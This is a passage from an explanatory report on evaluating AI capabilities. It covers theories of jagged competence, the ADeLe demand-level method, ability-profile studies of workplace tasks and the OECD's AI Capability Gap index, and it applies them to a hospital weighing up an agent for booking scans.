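The question of whether mathematics training transfers therefore has no single answer. The result comes from one fairly small model, and large developers train on many domains at once, partly to prevent this kind of forgetting. Even so, if a supplier has fine-tuned a general model on the hospital's booking records, the hospital should repeat the tests of other abilities, such as writing clearly to patients, because the original model's scores may no longer apply.

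A much smaller experiment shows how training can teach part of a skill but not the rest. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained tiny networks on an invented game. In each round, four weights go into five slots, and the network has to predict the next round. The right prediction depends on the total in slot 1 and on what happened earlier, but not on the totals in the other four slots.

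After training, Tsiokos used a probe, a simple program that estimates a quantity from a network's internal state. It recovered the total in slot 1 with 97% to 98% accuracy, but the totals in the other slots with only 5% to 10%. A person who can add up slot 1 can also add up slot 2, since the arithmetic is the same, but the networks had not kept the slot 2 total in a readable form because the game never rewarded it.

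Further training could also damage a skill the network already had. Tsiokos started with a component that added up all five slots perfectly, then trained it on the prediction task. A single update introduced errors. Freezing the component prevented these errors. It is unknown whether large language models learn in the same patchy way, and Tsiokos presents this as something to test.

### Why are capabilities jagged?

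Epoch describes two possible worlds that could produce its general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not also produce exceptional mathematical ability. Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning results are evidence for some deep ability, since training on mathematics alone improved performance in other domains.

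In a contingent world, jaggedness follows the developers' priorities, and it may also follow what is easy to train. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a "verifier's rule", proposed by Wei in 2025, that the easier a task's result is to check, the easier it is to train AI on that task. The rule fits the gap between checkable and open-ended problems, but it does not easily explain METR's comparison. Programs can check whether an agent has changed a computer setting, just as they can check code, yet computer use was still far behind.

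In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains uneven AI performance without appealing to anybody's priorities. Gans represents a model's knowledge as points scattered at random along a line of possible tasks. The model is reliable near a point, but its answers are guesses in the gaps, so its errors are largest in the middle of the longest gaps.

Gans compares this to a bridge on pylons whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average experienced span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet a model's weak areas more often than a simple count of those areas would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones. More training data would therefore make a model better everywhere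 without making its abilities more even.

The argument is mathematical and has not been fitted to data on real models. It also assumes that new knowledge arrives at random. A developer who finds the longest gaps and fills them first would make the model's abilities more even, as Anthropic may have done with mathematics.

Several of these explanations could be true together, but they predict different results:

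| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| One deep ability | Training in one domain raises scores in unrelated ones |
| Developers' priorities | A test of something no developer has trained for is only weakly related to the general index |
| Ease of checking | Of two tasks that need the same skills, models improve faster on the one a program can mark |
| Random gaps in knowledge | A few new examples fix errors on similar cases and leave distant ones unchanged |
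| Form of the input | Errors disappear when the same information arrives as text |

Epoch proposed the test in the second row and explained why it is difficult. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure that a task is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract the most attention, which makes weak relations between domains look more common than they are.

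Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test with their picture puzzles. In their separate analysis of 156 models, one factor explained 75% of the variance across ten standard benchmarks. Scores on the picture puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with general performance, but this is weak evidence for separate abilities because only ten models were tested on the puzzles. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

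The explanation with the strongest evidence is the form of the input, because adding text to a picture changes one thing and leaves the problem the same. It is also the easiest explanation for a buyer to check. If the hospital's agent books the wrong scans from faxed referrals, staff can type out twenty of the faxes and run the agent on the typed versions. If the errors disappear, better text recognition may be enough to fix them. If they remain, the hospital can add worked examples of similar referrals to the agent's instructions and see whether only the similar cases improve.

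## Predicting performance on new tasks from an ability profile

A hospital cannot test an agent on every task it might assign. It could instead measure how much of each ability the agent has, work out how much of each ability a new task requires (the task's demand level for that ability), and compare the two. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues present such a method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025).

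### How ADeLe works

1. Write a rubric for each kind of demand. ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5+ and three example questions per level. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, because either can make a question harder without requiring more ability.

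2. Rate the test questions. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each question with each rubric and assigns a level. A basic sum gets a low level for quantitative reasoning, for example, and an olympiad proof gets a high one.

3. Run the system on the questions and sort the results by demand level. The curve for each ability uses only questions on which no other demand is higher. Otherwise a system that failed a question because it knew no chemistry might seem to be bad at logic.

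4. Fit a curve of success against demand level. The system's ability level is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The model Llama-3.1-405B has a level of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should answer about half of the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

5. Rate the new task with the same rubrics, and compare its demands with the system's abilities.

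Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison using a system with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0.

| | System's ability | Task's demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ability | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second ability | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Third ability | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Fourth ability | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The profile predicts failure because the second ability is two levels below what the task demands. A single overall score would suggest success, since the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5. The profile also shows what would change the prediction, such as raising the system's second ability to level 5 or using an easier version of the task that demands only level 1.

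An ability level is more stable than a benchmark score. Llama correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used for its natural science curve. If testers copied the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability level would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each demand level would be the same. The level also depends only on one model's results, whereas a general factor can change when researchers add other models to the comparison.

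It is less clear what a level means in human terms. Zhou and colleagues define the levels by the size of group needed to find somebody who can answer. At level 4, a group of 10,000 people should have more than a 95% chance of including at least one, which requires only about 3 in 10,000 people to be able to answer. But the preprint suggests level 4 for a well-known test that most five-year-olds pass, in which a child has to say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The levels are therefore best read as an order of difficulty, not as a measure of how many people could do the task.

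### What the ratings showed about benchmarks and models

Zhou and colleagues applied ADeLe to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The models were from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and DeepSeek, whose small reasoning models were trained on the output of its larger one. All date from before 2026, and they answered written questions instead of working as agents.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions, then revised their ratings together until they reached a consensus. Their original ratings had an average agreement of 0.83, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.86. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good enough.

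The ratings showed that many benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. A civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most other abilities, so a wrong answer does not show that the model's logic failed. The questions in three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can barely distinguish a good model from a very good one. Most of the 20 benchmarks hardly tested spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds at all.

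Knowing how much reasoning each benchmark demands helps with the dispute over whether language models reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the method, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another. The two scores do not conflict if the second benchmark demands more reasoning. An assessor who knows these demands can measure how much reasoning a model can do.

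The models' profiles also differed. Larger models had more knowledge. Reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics, as expected. They were also better at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though the last result is based on only about 300 questions.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program, called an assessor, for each model rather than simply subtracting demands from abilities. The assessor learned from the model's past results which combinations of demands led to failure, then estimated the model's chance of answering a new question correctly. Its inputs were the 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess.

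Zhou and colleagues compared this with two assessors that worked from the question's wording. One was a language model they had trained further to predict success, and the other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, they added a much simpler comparison, in which GPT-4o rated each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5.

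The table gives each method's AUC, which here measures how well the method separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong (guessing would score 0.5). The figures are averages weighted toward the stronger models.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe's demand levels | Further-trained language model | Word embeddings | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
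| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, ADeLe and the further-trained language model distinguished successes from failures equally well, but ADeLe's probabilities were more accurate. Their average error was about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for the language model. Once the questions had ratings, training ADeLe's assessor took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

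ADeLe outperformed the language model by more on new benchmarks, which are closer to a buyer's situation. But a single difficulty rating did almost as well there, with an AUC of 0.70 compared with ADeLe's 0.75. The 18 rubrics are therefore useful mainly because they show why a system is likely to fail, which a single rating does not. An agent that falls short in medical knowledge, for example, might be helped by access to the hospital's guidelines.

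The accuracy of the predictions also depended on the model. For GPT-4o, the AUC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, the strongest model in the study, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. A hospital in late 2026 would be using a strong reasoning model on an unfamiliar kind of task, so 0.71 is probably the best guide to the predictive accuracy it can expect.

Microsoft's summary gives a more optimistic figure of about 88% prediction accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which applies to new questions from familiar tasks. An AUC of 0.88 does not mean 88% of the predictions were right.

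Familiar benchmarks are easier to predict partly because of how their designers wrote the questions, which has little to do with ability. An assessor given only each question's unusualness, length and guessability had an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks.

Current models would be even harder to measure with these questions. Although the scales have no upper limit, the test collection does, and o1 already answered 84% of it correctly. When a model still succeeds often at level 5, its curve hardly falls within the tested range. The estimate of its ability then depends heavily on the assumption that success reaches zero at level 20, much as the estimate of Astra's time horizon without written steps depended on imaginary tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second set of rubrics for questions above level 5. An assessor would need those harder questions to profile a model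 such as GPT-6 Astra, and would need tasks that require many steps of action to profile agents.

### Matching AI systems to workplace activities

Rating a job's demands requires a collection of its tasks, which most jobs don't have. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, published by Prunty and colleagues in August 2026, uses information from employees instead. The team estimated the abilities of six AI systems from 19,535 benchmark questions, using demand ratings like ADeLe's. Three of the systems were from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini).

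The job information came from 410 employees in six domains:

- warehouses and logistics
- manufacturing, maintenance and repair
- numerical work, data and programming
- administration and planning
- customer service, marketing and human resources
- hospitality, sales and client care

Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities. Prunty and colleagues then scored how well each system suited each activity by combining the system's ability levels, giving more weight to abilities that received more points.

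| Ability | Average level of the six systems |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.6 |
| Social understanding | 4.1 |
| Language | 4.0 |
| Combining information and controlling attention | 3.7 |
| Memory for events | 3.2 |
| Planning actions | 2.0 |
| Working out the means to an end | 1.2 |
| Object permanence | 0.3 |

These levels depend heavily on the statistical model. The systems answered 59% of the questions that needed factual knowledge and 57% of those that needed means-to-an-end reasoning, yet their estimated levels for these abilities are 5.6 and 1.2. Nearly every question required both abilities, so the model had to infer from the pattern of failures which ability was lacking. It also had to extrapolate, because no question required level 5 of any ability.

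Prunty and colleagues checked the procedure on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set. The estimates matched the true levels well, with an average correlation of 0.84. But the simulated systems followed the statistical model's assumptions, so the check cannot show whether real systems follow them too.

For nearly every activity, employees in all six domains gave the most points to planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures. As a result, the ranking of the systems barely changed from one activity to the next, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18. A company could have made the same choice using a general index. The scores are more useful for comparing activities. At one company with 35 respondents, communicating and researching were the most promising uses of AI, while problem solving and using computers were important but most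 of the systems were poorly suited to them.

The scores cannot show whether a system is good enough for any of these activities, because the points measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the activity demands. Suppose nurses give language 70 points out of 100 both for sending appointment reminders and for telling patients about a worrying scan. The second activity demands far more language ability. A system with a language level of 3 might write good reminders and bad letters about scans, but it would get the same credit for language in both. The scores can show that one system suits the work better than another, but neither may be good enough to do it.

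Employees may also overlook abilities they use without noticing. Few chose object permanence, perhaps because warehouse workers don't think of knowing that a hidden box still exists as a skill. As a result, object permanence had little effect on the AI systems' scores, even though it was their weakest ability.

### The OECD's gap index for occupations

In May 2026 the OECD published an AI exposure measure that uses thresholds. It compares the levels an occupation requires on the OECD's nine ability scales with the levels AI has reached, and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the occupation requires. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the results for several groups among roughly 900 occupations.

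| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Teaching | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry workers have gaps at or near zero. Psychiatrists, judges, firefighters and chief executives are among the occupations with the largest gaps.

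If the exposure measure rests on the OECD's ratings from November 2024, it shows how close AI was to meeting each occupation's requirements two years ago, and it probably overstates the current gaps for work that depends on reasoning. It may also rank the occupations in the wrong order. Suppose that under the old ratings AI falls one level short of one job's requirements, only in problem solving, and one level short of another's, only in manipulation. The two jobs then have equal gaps. If AI has since risen from level 2 to level 3 in problem solving, as the mathematics results of 2025 suggest it may have, only the first gap has closed.

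The OECD also calculated that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. Some of that scenario may already be true, so a government using the index should ask for new ratings before planning any retraining.

Even with new ratings, a gap of zero would not mean that an AI system can do the job. The OECD's ratings combine different systems, so a job may have no gap only because one system meets its language requirements and another meets its vision requirements. A total can also hide a shortfall that prevents a system from doing the work. Food preparation has a much smaller gap than legal work, but a robot that drops wet plates cannot wash up, while a language model can still draft a contract despite many gaps. The OECD presents the index as a measure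 of potential exposure because the effect on jobs will also depend on regulation and how organisations adopt AI. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD may extend the work to single tasks, which would be more useful to an employer.

### Language models as raters

Zhou and colleagues checked whether it was circular to have GPT-4o rate the questions used to test other language models, since GPT-4o might both give the wrong level to a question it misunderstands and fail to answer it. They found little connection between GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters and its wrong answers. The average correlation was −0.06, although each ability had only a small sample. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater also made almost no difference to the predictions. Prunty and colleagues add that the rater only applies rubrics written by human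 experts.

These are good answers for benchmark questions but weaker ones for a hospital's tasks, which are less tidy and for which nobody has compared the language model's ratings with people's. A hospital can check with little effort whether the ratings agree by having two nurses rate thirty of its own cases and comparing their ratings with the model's.

Some abilities are missing because raters could not agree on them. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 abilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate the demands separately. They dropped two abilities, ignoring distractions and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), because the models' ratings for each were almost unrelated. A follow-up agent depends on prospective memory more than on almost anything else, since its job is to remember in six weeks that a patient needs a scan.

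ADeLe's rubrics also do not cover vision, hearing or spatial navigation, and both studies tested models without the tools and notes that an agent uses in practice. Notes could make up for poor memory, so a profile of the model alone may underestimate the agent. It may also overestimate the agent if the job needs an ability the profile doesn't measure. The hospital should list what its task requires before looking at any profile, and directly test any required ability that the profile leaves out.

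### When strengths cover for weaknesses

The worked example assumed that a strong ability cannot compensate for a weak one, but sometimes it can. For example, someone who cannot see a caller's face may recognise the voice. In other tasks the assumption holds. If an agent misreads a phone number on a faxed referral, even extensive medical knowledge will not help it dial the right number.

Zhou and colleagues tested a simple formula that makes the problem easy to see. It converts the difference between an ability a and a demand d into a probability,

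1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

and then averages the probabilities. In the example with four abilities, they are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. (The full formula also allows for guessing, which is left out here.)

| Rule for combining the probabilities | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Lowest one | 12% |
| Geometric mean | 52% |
| Ordinary average | 67% |

The same profile predicts failure under one rule and success under another. This is partly because the formula includes the two abilities the task does not need. Without them, the geometric mean falls to 34%. The trained assessor learns from results how much one ability makes up for another. On familiar tasks, it had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the best version of the formula that Zhou and colleagues tried.

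The choice of rule matters less for ranking systems. When Prunty and colleagues varied their rule widely, almost 12 of the 15 pairs of systems stayed in the same order on average. A company drawing up a shortlist can therefore use any reasonable rule. To decide whether a system is good enough, the company should ask, for each ability, whether anything else could substitute for it. If not, the system should have to meet at least the task's demand for that ability.

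### Piloting a task after a favourable prediction

A favourable prediction is a reason to run a pilot, which is also how Prunty and colleagues intend their scores to be used. Suppose the profile suggests that an agent can handle missed appointments. The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 100 recent cases in the form in which they arrived, including faxes and misspelt notes. Rate their demands and sort them into routine and difficult. If some cases demand more than the questions behind the profile did, treat the prediction for those cases as a guess.

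2. Write down the expected success rate for each group, and the result that would end the pilot. One letter sent to the wrong patient might be enough.

3. Let the agent work on copies of the cases while staff handle the real ones as usual. A nurse then grades both sets of work without knowing which is which.

4. Compare the results with the prediction separately for each group. Suppose the hospital expected 95% success on 60 routine cases and 60% on 40 difficult ones, which makes 81 successes. If the agent succeeds on 48 routine cases and 33 difficult ones, the total is exactly 81, but the prediction was wrong. The agent is failing at easy work for a reason that the profile missed, and the hospital should find it before going further.

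5. If the results hold up, give the agent a small number of real routine cases, with a person approving each message and booking. Staff keep the difficult cases. Record how long corrections take, and follow each patient until the scan has happened, because a forgotten appointment may not show for weeks.

6. Remove approvals one kind of action at a time, starting with those that are easiest to undo. Continue to check a random sample, and repeat the third and fourth steps whenever the supplier changes the model or its harness.
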